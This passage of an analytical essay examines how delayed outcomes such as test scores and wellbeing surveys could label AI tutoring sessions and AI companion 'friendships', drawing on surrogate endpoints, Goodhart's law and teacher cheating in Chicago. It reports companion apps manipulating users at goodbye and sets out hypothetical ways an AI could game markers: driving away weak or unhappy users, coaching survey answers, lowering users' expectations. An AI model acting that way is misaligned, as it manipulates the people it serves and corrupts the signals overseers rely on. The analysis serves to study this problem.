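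De Freitas points out that the paired students met briefly in person first, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student might also introduce you to other people, which would be a real benefit of knowing someone but wouldn't show that texting a person is better in itself. The students were surrounded by potential friends, and the researchers think companions might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

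The successful partners were randomly chosen students who had been texting for two weeks. Some pairs may have become friends, but most probably hadn't had time. Even if the result is accurate, labeling relationships by reduced loneliness would have marked these as genuine friendships, when they may have been only pleasant company.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues supports the idea that AI can displace time with people, even for users who aren't looking for a companion. During the two weeks, those who had given up AI saw more people in person, and some said they asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. Their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the other group. But they knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers, and 86% of them completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the other group.

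The broader measures did not detect this change in people's social lives. A developer checking on friendship would do better to ask about loneliness or company than about life in general, but these narrower questions are also closer to asking people whether they have friends. Two weeks after the break, the people who had given up AI for longer also felt more competent, by 0.18 standard deviations, but nobody tested what they could do, so it is unclear whether they had learned more.

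### The experience machine and the deceived businessman

The trials test whether companions make people feel better, and a longer or larger trial could give a clearer result. But even a perfect measure of how people feel might not show whether they have real friends.

Someone inside Nozick's experience machine would score very well on all of these questionnaires, because they would feel good, find their life meaningful and report that many people supported them. Nozick argued that if nothing mattered to us except how life feels from the inside, we would have no reason to refuse the machine. Most of us think we do have a reason, so something else must matter too. He suggested that we want to actually do certain things, be a certain kind of person and have contact with a reality that nobody manufactured.

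One objection is that people may refuse to plug in mostly because they don't want to give up the life they know. Suppose you learned that you had been in the machine since birth and could leave for a real life you knew nothing about. You might well hesitate, even if you would never have chosen to enter it.

In an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that involves no machine, a businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him only to borrow the car, his neighbors pretended to respect him because he gave to charity, and his partner had embezzled so much that the company was about to fail.

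Like Hooker's contented man, he would have reported high life satisfaction. Waiting longer wouldn't have helped, because he never found out, but asking his wife and children in private might have.

Kagan distinguishes how well a person's life goes from how well off the person is. Perhaps the man's life went badly, because it was full of failure and betrayal, but he was no worse off, because none of it changed anything in him. If so, the measure could be right about how well off he was without showing whether anyone loved him, and a developer who used it to label his friendships would still get them wrong.

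### The grieving friend

Wellbeing measures can also make a genuine friendship look hollow. Suppose a woman's closest friend of thirty years dies. For the next year she feels sad most days, reports being lonely and rates her life a 4 instead of her usual 8. A developer who labeled friendships by later wellbeing would mark this one as hollow, although she is grieving because she lost something valuable. She might have felt better if she had only lost touch with a flatterer she no longer believed.

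Treating grief as evidence of genuine friendship would not fix this, because people also grieve for AI companions. In research that De Freitas describes, users of the companion app Replika expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology in the study, and expected only a pet's death to be worse. When an update removed Replika's erotic roleplay feature, users' posts online became sadder, and more users wrote as if their companion's old personality had died. Their grief shows how attached they were, but not whether the companion cared about them.

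### If only experience matters

A hedonist can reply that the businessman lost nothing. Because we know about the deception, it is hard to think about his life without imagining how he would feel if he found out. Deception also usually harms people in the end, so we have good reason to dislike it, and the dislike may persist even when we are told that this deception did no harm.

On this view, a measure that accurately tracked how the man felt would capture everything that mattered to his well-being. Frequent reports of feelings would do this better than a question about life satisfaction, which asks for a judgment. The hedonist can also explain the case of the grieving friend. Her grief is bad for her, but we have to weigh it against the thirty years she enjoyed her friend's company, which a survey in the year after the funeral leaves out.

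This position is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone tell a genuine friend from a hollow one. If the businessman had been married to someone who loved him and had felt the same every day, the measure would give that marriage the same score as his actual one. The hedonist accepts this because, on that view, the two marriages were equally good for the businessman.

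## From a delayed outcome to a label on one case

In Li's trial, students who spent two weeks texting a fellow student became less lonely on average. A university could reasonably conclude that pairing students up is a good idea, but it still wouldn't know which pairs had become friends. Most of the evidence about later outcomes has this limitation, because researchers report an average effect on a group and a label has to apply to a single case.

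### What an average leaves open

Suppose a school has 200 students and gives a random half of them an AI tutor. A month later, 60 of the 100 tutored students pass an unaided test, compared with 50 of the others. If we ignore chance differences between the two halves, the tutor raised the pass rate by 10 percentage points. But we can't tell from this difference how many of the 60 passes were due to the tutor.

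The tutor could have helped 10 students pass and harmed nobody. The tutor could also have helped 50 students pass who would otherwise have failed, and caused 40 to fail who would otherwise have passed. The pass rates would be the same in both cases. The school can't tell which happened, because no student took the test both with and without having had the tutor.

One of the 60 might have pasted every exercise into the tutor and copied back the answers, then passed because her brother taught her the material at home. Her tutoring sessions would have been hollow, even though the tutor helps students on average. If a developer labeled every session with this tutor as genuine, training would make the tutor more likely to repeat what it did with her.

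Her unaided test result is still decent evidence of what she knows and, despite the usual weaknesses of such tests, is all we need to label her knowledge. But the label that matters for training the tutor is the one on her sessions with it, and for that we also need to know how she would have done without them.

For knowledge, researchers can partly get around this. A researcher could take 40 topics, have one student study a random 20 with the tutor and the rest without it, and compare how many of each the student remembers. That would estimate the tutor's effect on a single person. But with only 20 topics on each side, the share remembered would have to be roughly 44 percentage points higher with the tutor for the researcher to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The result still wouldn't show whether the tutor helped with any particular topic. Researchers can't run the same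 experiment on a friendship, because they can't randomly assign when a person has the friend and when they don't.

A developer may not need verdicts on single cases. Someone choosing between two tutors only needs to know which is better on average. Even for training, a developer could label each session by the student's later test score. The errors in these labels cancel out over many students if the developer assigns the different ways of teaching at random, but this can take a very large number of students.

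### Delay and competing causes

Raters can judge every reply as soon as they read it. If a student has 60 conversations with a tutor over a school term and then takes one exam, raters can rate all 60 conversations, but there is only one exam score, and it doesn't show which conversations helped. A friendship marker that takes six months to collect has the same problem, with many more conversations that could have affected it.

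During the wait, teachers, friends, a phone and perhaps a second chatbot can also influence the student. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education, students who said they used AI chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't, in data from PISA, the OECD's international school tests. Andreas Schleicher, who heads education at the OECD, cautioned that this doesn't show that chatbots caused the gap. Struggling students may be more likely to ask a chatbot for help.

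Random assignment deals with this when we compare two groups, because good teachers and distracting phones should be about equally common in both, but a single student has no comparison group.

### How many people it takes

The smaller an effect is, the more people researchers need to detect it. For two equal groups, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{d^2}$$

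Here $n$ is the number of people in each group and $d$ is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 sets 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, $n$ is about 1,570.

That is the number of people who must remain at the end of the study. In the year-long study of Character.AI users, only 37% answered the second survey. At the same dropout rate, researchers would have to recruit about 4,200 people per group, or roughly 8,500 in all.

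The table applies the formula to four effects and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The first is from a Jinan University trial that Contractor and Reyes summarize. Medical students who reviewed orthopedics with ChatGPT for a week scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam. The second is the math gain that Google DeepMind (2026) reported for students who used its Guided Learning tool in an eight-week trial. The smallest is the same size as the indirect effects in the Character.AI study.

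| Difference in standard deviations | People needed per group at the end | Recruits per group if 37% stay | Chance that a random person from the better group outscores one from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 98 | 265 | 61% |
| 0.258 | 236 | 640 | 57% |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 4,200 | 53% |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 106,000 | 51% |

Recruiting more people makes the average more precise but does not change the last column, which is what matters for labeling a single person.

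The formula also assumes that researchers assign people one at a time. Schools often have to assign whole classes, and classmates' scores tend to be similar because they share a teacher. If classes have 25 students and a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, the number of students needed per group rises by a factor of 3.4, from 1,570 to about 5,300.

### People who drop out

Recruiting extra people makes up for the lost numbers but doesn't correct the kind of bias that dropout may have caused in the Character.AI study. Suppose 1,000 people get an AI companion and 1,000 don't, and the companion has no effect. After a year, half of each group is doing well. In the group without the companion, 37% of people answer the second survey, whether they are doing well or badly. In the companion group, people who are doing well have mostly lost interest in the app and the survey, so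 only 30% of them answer, compared with 44% of those doing badly.

Each group then returns 370 surveys. Half of the respondents in the group without the companion are doing well, compared with only 150, or 41%, in the companion group. The companion appears to have harmed people although it had no effect, and checking the response rates would not reveal the problem because they are equal. Recruiting ten times as many people would produce the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

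Short trials lose people as well. At Jinan, 15 of the 125 students withdrew from a study that lasted a week.

When someone leaves before the follow-up, their case has no label. If people tend to delete a companion app when they make a close friend, a developer who trains only on completed follow-ups will rarely see the conversations that came before a new friendship, which may be the most useful ones to learn from.

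### Early measures that stand in for late ones

Researchers in medicine and economics also face slow outcomes, and often use a surrogate, an early measure that predicts the later outcome. A developer might use a quiz at the end of a tutoring session as a surrogate for what the student remembers a year later.

It isn't enough that students with high quiz scores tend to remember more. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice gave a stricter condition. Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the person received should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

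$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$$

$T$ is the treatment, $S$ is the surrogate and $Y$ is the later outcome. Suppose one tutor drills students on questions very like the quiz and another teaches the method behind them. Two students, one from each tutor, both score 80 on the quiz. If we still expect the second student to do better next year, the condition fails, and quiz scores will overstate how good the drilling tutor is. The Air Force Academy's calculus exam may have failed this way, since professors whose students did well on it didn't reliably produce students who did well later.

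A single early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several:

1. In an older set of data that includes the long-term outcome, fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measures.
2. In the new experiment, collect only the early measures and use the formula to predict each person's outcome.
3. Compare the average prediction between the treated and untreated groups.

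Suppose that in the older data, a student's score after a year rises by 0.2 points for each point on the end-of-session quiz, and by 0.5 for each point on an explanation task a week later. A new tutor raises quiz scores by 10 points but lowers explanation scores by 6. The index predicts that the score after a year will change by 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 point, although a developer who looked only at the quiz would have approved the tutor.

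The method works only if Prentice's condition holds for the early measures taken together and the formula stays the same between the old data and the new experiment. Athey and colleagues tried it on a California job-training program where researchers had followed people for nine years. They could estimate the program's average effect on employment over all nine years from employment in the first year and a half.

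The index saves a lot of time, but its result is still an average. It also gives a number for each person, but a surrogate that is good enough to compare two treatments can still be too inaccurate to label one case. Suppose the index correlates at 0.5 with the real outcome, which would be respectable for predicting human behavior a year ahead. If we used it to label people as above or below the median outcome, and the index and the outcome both followed a bell curve, a third of the labels would be wrong.

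### When the surrogate improves and the outcome worsens

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and these seemed likely to save lives. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) describes a trial that tested this. The trial admitted only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so treatment had worked for all of them by the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats.

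Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

The extra beats did predict death, but a damaged heart can cause both, in which case removing the beats doesn't repair the heart. The drugs also seem to have triggered fatal rhythms themselves, and counting extra beats before the trial didn't reveal that risk.

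A tutor could produce the same pattern. Students who finish more exercises usually learn more, so a developer might use finished exercises as a surrogate for learning. A tutor that gives away the answers would raise the number of finished exercises but lower learning, because students could finish them without the effort that had helped them learn.

Even the drug trial, with its very clear average result, doesn't show whether the drugs killed a particular patient. If the drugs saved nobody, about 26 of the 63 patients who died would have died anyway, so the chance that a drug killed any particular one of them is a little under 60%.

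### OpenAI's measurement suite

The largest current attempt to collect delayed outcomes for an AI system comes from OpenAI. It began with a trial of study mode, a setting that makes ChatGPT guide students through a problem instead of answering it. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than 300 college students prepared for two exams, some with one of two versions of study mode and some with ordinary web search and no AI.

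In microeconomics, students who had been offered study mode scored about 15% higher. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. These are averages over everyone who was offered the tool, including those who barely used it. Each average also applies to only one exam, so the microeconomics result is weak evidence about a neuroscience session.

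OpenAI concluded that exam scores collected over a short period miss too much, and in March 2026 it announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. It has five parts:

| Part | What it does | Closest equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Change how the model teaches | None, since this is the thing under test |
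| Interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in conversations and tag features such as engagement | None, since they only sort the conversations |
| Quality graders | Score each moment on whether the student reached the goal and whether the model taught well | Rating |
| Longitudinal graders | Follow one student's persistence, engagement and study strategies across conversations | Possible surrogate |
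| Standardized measures | Test abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access | Outcome marker |

Schools can add exam scores, attendance and classroom observations. OpenAI also wants to track recall, or how accurately a student remembers material from earlier conversations, which is close to tested retention. But the suite delivers its standardized measures through ChatGPT, so without supervision they could mislead in the same way as unsupervised ALEKS placement tests.

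The suite's quality graders score each learning moment, so single cases do get a label. But these scores are based on the conversation, not on a later outcome. They would become useful surrogates for later exam results if the researchers showed that versions of the tutor with higher scores also produce better results. This would take many trials, because comparing two versions gives only one such check.

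OpenAI (2026) already describes the suite as the starting point for its deployments in several countries, including Greece and Kazakhstan, although validation of the suite is still under way.

### The Estonian trial

Most of that validation is taking place in Estonia, through a national program called AI Leap. The program gives upper-secondary students a version of ChatGPT that asks questions before it helps. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes a randomized trial that combines students' chat logs with standardized tests and tracks their motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation.

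OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month study of roughly 20,000 students. Visak (2026), the program's head, puts the number in the study at more than 9,000 in *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26*, so the larger figure may count everyone with access to the app.

If the researchers could assign 9,000 students individually to two equal groups and lost none of them, they could detect an average difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. But of the 19,674 students the program had invited by May 2026, 12,417 had opened an account and only 5,705 (29%) used the app that month. If the app raised learning by 0.1 standard deviations among users and did nothing for anyone else, offering it to everyone would raise the average by only 0.029. Detecting that would take about 18,600 students per group, more than the program has. A comparison group without AI would also be hard to maintain,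 since all the students got access to the app in late January 2026 and can use ordinary ChatGPT.

No learning results had been published by late November 2026. Visak planned interim results for the 2026/27 school year and results on the program's impact for 2027/28.

The app will probably have changed by then. In a spring survey, 182 students rated their satisfaction at 3.07 out of 5 on average, against a target of 4.2. Their main complaint was that the app asks too many questions, and some said ordinary ChatGPT was better. About 900 students had tested the app the previous autumn, and according to Apolitical they liked being asked questions. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026) reports that Visak now expects a redesign, because an app that only asks questions may not appeal to enough students. The redesign is supposed to follow research on learning as well as students' habits.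 Jaan Aru, who leads the impact study, told the same meeting that guiding students step by step supports learning better, but that students may not prefer it.

Satisfaction and use are therefore already influencing the app, a year or more before anyone knows whether it works. This was roughly the plan from the start, since slides by Visak (2025) propose judging short-term impact by usage patterns and user feedback, and long-term impact by university evaluations. The plan is reasonable for running a program, because students can't learn from an app they won't open. But it treats satisfaction as a surrogate for learning, and the Harvard physics students were less satisfied with the class that taught them more. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, OpenAI's own report warns that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that the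 supplier can't refuse.

When the results arrive, they will describe the version that students used during the trial. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* proposes research collaborations that continue across model releases, which would help if the researchers keep the same measures and repeat the comparison for each new version. A formula that predicts exam results from students' chat logs with an app that asks questions may not work for an app that gives more direct answers.

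The Estonian data could show whether one version of the app teaches more than another, and perhaps for which subjects or kinds of student. A student's own test scores could show what that student knows. But the data can't show whether a particular conversation taught the student anything, and a developer would need to label individual conversations.

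## What it means to game a marker

Delay, dropout and competing causes make an outcome hard to interpret even when nobody is trying to influence it. Training a system on that outcome adds another problem, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the marker, whether or not that behavior produces genuine friendship or knowledge.

### Gaming, improvement and error

Gaming, or raising a marker without producing the good, is one reason a score might rise. Suppose a student's score on a fractions test goes from 60 to 75. If she has learned more about fractions, the rise is real improvement. If she guessed well, it is random error. If she has become a better reader and the test is full of long word problems, it is mismeasurement, because the test partly measures reading. If her tutor showed her the questions beforehand, the tutor has gamed the test.

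*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), a mathematical study of people who face a series of tests, writes the score as

$$z = x + a^{+} + a^{-}$$

Here $x$ is true ability, $a^{+}$ is effort spent on improving and $a^{-}$ is effort spent on gaming. Both kinds of effort raise the score $z$ equally, so someone who sees only $z$ can't tell them apart. Improvement carries over to the next test as part of $x$, although skills fade without practice. Gaming leaves $x$ unchanged, so it has to be repeated for each test. The model also assumes that gaming is easier than improving.

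Random error is easier to correct for than gaming. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest players will usually be a little less skilled than their height suggests, but a coach who knows how loosely height and skill are related can allow for this. The correction works because players can't make themselves taller in response to the coach's rule. When people do respond to a rule, the old relationship can no longer be used to work out the correction.

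Gaming doesn't require bad intentions. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes a classification that separates adversaries who game a proxy from cases where changing the proxy fails to change the goal. The result for labeling is the same in both cases. The heart drugs of the 1980s, for example, suppressed extra beats without saving lives. An AI system that training has pushed toward higher scores may likewise have no intent to deceive.

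Whether an action games a marker depends on what the marker is meant to indicate. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of testing want teachers to work harder, teach more and work more effectively, and nobody wants them to cheat. Coaching and moving class time toward tested topics are harder to classify. If a teacher spends an extra month on fractions because the test covers them, the students will really know more about fractions. Their scores will accurately reflect that knowledge but overstate how much mathematics they know overall.

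### Goodhart, Campbell and where effort goes

The best-known warning about targets comes from monetary policy. Britain changed how it managed money in 1971, and the economist Charles Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience troublesome and at times unhappy. Central banks in several countries hoped to control inflation by controlling the money supply, so each tended to target the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had targeted.

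Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." In a recollection reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited evidence. The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly claimed that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it. He added that the statistic will also increasingly distort the activity it is meant to monitor. For example, when a program in Texarkana promised to pay teaching contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, the contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

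Neither claim holds in every case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, and examines what to expect of the goal as we select for higher values of the proxy. In some cases the goal rises to its maximum, but in the worst case it falls to its minimum. A developer therefore has to consider how a system could raise the particular marker being used.

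Gaming a marker can mean shifting effort toward what it measures and away from what it leaves out. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) cites a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom for the argument that rewarding test results leads teachers to neglect whatever the test leaves out. A tutor might have ten hours with a student to divide between drill, which raises the test score, and discussing why the methods work, which the test ignores. Left alone, the tutor might spend five hours on each. If we pay the tutor for the test score, every hour of discussion costs the tutor money, so all ten hours may go to drill. A bigger bonus makes this more likely, and no bonus could be better for the student.

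Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when a score can still reward the real work. In their example, a student's grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. But if the test and homework each count for half, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5.

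A teacher can find weights that make studying the best choice whenever

$$\frac{\text{test points from studying}}{\text{test points from cheating}} + \frac{\text{homework points from studying}}{\text{homework points from copying}} \geq 1$$

In the example, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the sum would be 0.8. The student could then match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, and use the other 12 minutes to raise the grade further. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores would get this student to study at all.

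This result is encouraging if an evaluator can find several markers that all rise with genuine friendship or knowledge, while each trick raises only one of them. However, it assumes that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort adds to each score. A teacher might estimate this for homework, but nobody knows it for friendship.

### A hundred apparent friendships

Suppose a developer has 100 apparent friendships, 80 genuine and 20 hollow. A marker passes 90% of the genuine ones and 20% of the hollow ones. Then 72 genuine and 4 hollow friendships pass, so 72 of the 76, or about 95%, are genuine.

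Now suppose exploiters find out what the marker measures and shape the hollow friendships until 90% of those pass too. Then 18 hollow friendships pass along with 72 genuine ones, so 80% of the friendships that pass are genuine. That is the same percentage as among all the friendships, so a pass no longer helps the developer tell genuine friendships from hollow ones.

| Share of hollow friendships that pass | Number that pass in total | Share of those that are genuine |
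|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76 | 95% |
| 50% | 82 | 88% |
| 90% | 90 | 80% |
| 100% | 92 | 78% |

In the last row, hollow friendships pass more reliably than genuine ones, so a pass is slight evidence against friendship.

As the marker lost its value, passes rose from 76 to 90. They would also have risen to 90 if all 20 hollow friendships had become genuine. Someone who watches only the pass rate therefore can't tell whether the hollow friendships became genuine or the marker lost its value.

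Gaming can also change how many hollow friendships there are. If an easy imitation attracts another 100 exploiters who also pass 90% of the time, only 72 of the 180 friendships that pass will be genuine, or 40%.

### Gaming a test of retention

The Texarkana contractors drilled students on questions they knew would be on the test. A milder version of this is common, and Jacob and Levitt note that much of the improvement under high-stakes testing has not appeared on other tests that seem to measure the same skills.

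Schools can also choose who takes the test. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) summarizes research which found that schools under pressure placed more students in special education and were especially likely to suspend disruptive students during testing periods. An AI tutor could get a similar result by discouraging weak students until they quit before the follow-up test.

The crudest way to game a test score is to alter the answers. Jacob and Levitt looked for this in Chicago's public schools, using records from more than 35,000 classrooms in the 1990s. They searched for classes where scores jumped one year and then rose very little, or fell, the next, and for strange patterns in the answers, such as a block of students giving identical answers to a run of hard questions. Honest classrooms rarely show both signs, so an excess of classrooms with both suggests cheating. They estimated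 that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of classrooms a year.

Cheating increased when more depended on the scores. From 1996 the district put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading, and began holding back students in some grades who scored below a minimum. By the strictest definition, about 1.1% of classrooms cheated on any one subject test. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate by 0.43 percentage points and the rule on holding students back raised it by about 0.65. Classrooms well above average showed no significant change.

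Teachers most often cheated for students a little below the national median, who needed only a few extra points to pass it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) predicts something similar in its mathematical model, where people close to a pass mark choose manipulation, which is risky but takes little effort, over improvement, which is certain to work but takes more. A marker that turns a score into "genuine" or "hollow" has a pass mark of this kind built in.

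In spring 2002 the district let Jacob and Levitt choose classrooms for a retest. Specially trained district staff gave a different version of the exam a few weeks after the first. The table shows the reading results, on a scale where a typical student gains about 15 points a year. (The random group combines reading and math.)

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
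|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusually large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The retest exposed the inflated gains and also cleared the teachers whose students had really learned a lot.

According to the Chicago Reporter, an earlier version of the study estimated that cheating explained at most 10% of the city's gains. Someone who wanted to know whether Chicago's scores had risen could almost have ignored the cheating. But more than half of the reading gain in the most suspicious classrooms was false, so anyone using the gains to label individual teachers would have made serious mistakes.

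### Gaming reciprocity

Exchange is easy to prompt or buy. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention that restaurants could pay people to write good reviews or check in at the door. An app could remind two users of each other's birthdays and write their greetings. Its log would show a balanced exchange between two people who might never have thought of each other.

Companion apps already use tactics that would raise message counts. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in six popular apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and the researchers classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish,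 which focuses on wellness, gave no manipulative replies, so the tactics are avoidable.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. People who got an ordinary goodbye in return sent an average of 0.23 more messages after saying goodbye. The average was 3.60 when the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, and 1.59 even for a reply in which the companion grabbed the user by the arm.

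Curiosity explained the extra messages after the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained part of the increase for all the tactics. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept chatting, and found that 75.4% of these people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one told the chatbot to take care of itself too. A marker based on returned messages would count all of these replies as reciprocity.

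Longer conversations are valuable to the companies behind these apps, which earn money from advertising, subscriptions and other purchases. The companies were not trying to pass a test of friendship. A company could also end up with these tactics without anyone writing them deliberately, by trying many versions of a companion and keeping whichever one holds users longest.

A later marker would catch some of this. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others, especially when the companion was coercive or needy. But a company that also trained on cancellations would still have a reason to keep any tactics that users didn't resent.

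### Gaming a wellbeing measure

A wellbeing average can rise because unhappy respondents drop out. Suppose 80 users rate their lives 7 out of 10 and 20 rate theirs 3, for an average of 6.2. If half of the unhappy users leave before the survey, the average rises to about 6.6, although nobody's life has improved. An app could cause this by giving unhappy users such dull replies that they stop using it.

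A companion can coach a user's answers without lying, for example by spending the ten minutes before the survey reminding the user of the best moments of the month. Every memory might be accurate, but the user would probably give a higher rating than if the companion had asked about the rent.

A companion could also lower the user's expectations by repeatedly saying that most adults have no close friends and that one person who answers messages is plenty. A lonely user might then sincerely rate their social life 7 instead of 5. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that an AI can shift such standards, although the flattering AI in that study seems to have raised them.

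Lowering expectations isn't always gaming. A counselor who persuades someone to stop comparing their career with their brother's may have done them a lot of good. A hedonist would count any lasting increase in contentment as a real improvement, while an objective-list theorist would want to know whether the lonely user still had no friends. So the two could disagree about whether a companion had gamed the measure.

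A later test can expose an altered exam answer, but waiting longer gives a companion that talks to someone every day more chances to influence that person's answers.

### What gaming costs

People are less likely to cheat when cheating takes more work. In Chicago, teachers whose classes included more than one grade would have had to falsify two different tests, and they were 65% less likely to cheat than teachers with a single grade.

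The effort needed to game a marker has to be compared with the effort needed to produce the good it is meant to track. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, when improvement takes enough effort, everyone who tries to change their result does so by manipulation. This is a problem for markers of friendship, because friendship takes months or years to build.

| Marker | A cheap way to game it | What gaming requires | What the genuine good requires |
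|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised retention test | The student asks a chatbot | A few seconds | Hours of study |
| Supervised retention test with new questions | Alter answers or keep weak students away | Access to the answers or control over who attends | Hours of study |
| Count of messages or small favors | Prompts, payments or hooks | A line of text or a little money | Long acquaintance and care |
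| Costly favors | A sacrifice that the exploiter expects to recover | Real time or money | Long acquaintance and care |
| Wellbeing questionnaire | Lower expectations or lose unhappy respondents | Conversation | A better life |

Nobody has measured how hard each marker is to game on a common scale, so this comparison is rough. A supervised test with new questions is probably the hardest for an AI tutor to game, because the tutor can't change the students' answers. A wellbeing questionnaire is probably the easiest for an AI companion to game, because the companion only has to talk to the user, which it already does.

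Repeated tests can make honesty the better strategy. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) compares people who never game with people who never improve over a long series of tests designed to encourage improvement. In its simulations, never gaming did better than any random mixture of strategies, probably because skill carries over from one test to the next. Repeated tests should therefore help identify genuine knowledge, but a companion that has lowered someone's expectations may benefit from those lower expectations at every later survey.

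### Defenses and their gaps

Writing new questions for every test would have stopped the Texarkana contractors, but it is hard to keep a test completely unfamiliar. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can learn about a secret rule by watching the decisions it produces, and that secrecy favors insiders. The economist Derek Neal notes in slides for the World Bank that to compare this year's fifth-graders with last year's, testers need to know in advance how some of the questions compare, for example by repeating them. Teachers can then coach students on what they expect to be on the test, and since class time is roughly fixed, the coaching replaces teaching. A developer comparing this month's tutor with last month's would have the same problem. New questions also don't prevent altered answers or missing students.

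Using several markers works only if the same trick can't raise them all. Suppose the developer with 100 friendships adds a second marker with the original pass rates and requires friendships to pass both. If exploiters can game only the first marker, and the two results are otherwise unrelated, about 65 genuine and 4 hollow friendships will pass. The genuine share returns to 95%, but 15 genuine friendships now fail instead of 8. If exploiters can game both markers, about 16 hollow friendships pass and the share falls to 80% again. A second questionnaire answered by the same charmed user would offer little protection, so it would be better to ask the supposed friend or check for help that required sacrifice.

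Audits worked well in Chicago but reached few people. Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 classrooms cheated each year, while the budget allowed at most 120 retests, some of which had to go to honest classrooms for comparison. A few principals and parents refused to take part. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the decade before 2002 where the district had punished anyone for this kind of cheating.

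The screening that decides which teachers to audit also misses a lot of cheating. When Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating by changing six answers to correct ones for half of a class, their method caught it less than 60% of the time. When they changed three answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught it only 4% of the time. But a teacher who honestly helped half the class get six more questions right had only a 2% chance of being flagged.

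An audit also requires that the thing it checks has stayed the same. A new examiner can still test whether a student can add fractions. But if a companion has persuaded someone to expect less from life, that person will sincerely give a second interviewer the same rating of 7, so the second interview won't reveal the change.

Examiners with no stake in the results lack an obvious temptation to cheat. Chicago teachers who gave the exam to their own students were roughly 50% more likely to cheat, and an outside evaluator discovered what the Texarkana contractors had done. Neutral examiners can prevent altered answers fairly easily, but they can't prevent narrow teaching, and they usually meet the respondent only after the system has had weeks to influence them. People may also try less hard when nothing depends on the result. This seems to have mattered little in Chicago, where the randomly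 chosen classes lost only 2.3 points on a retest that didn't count.

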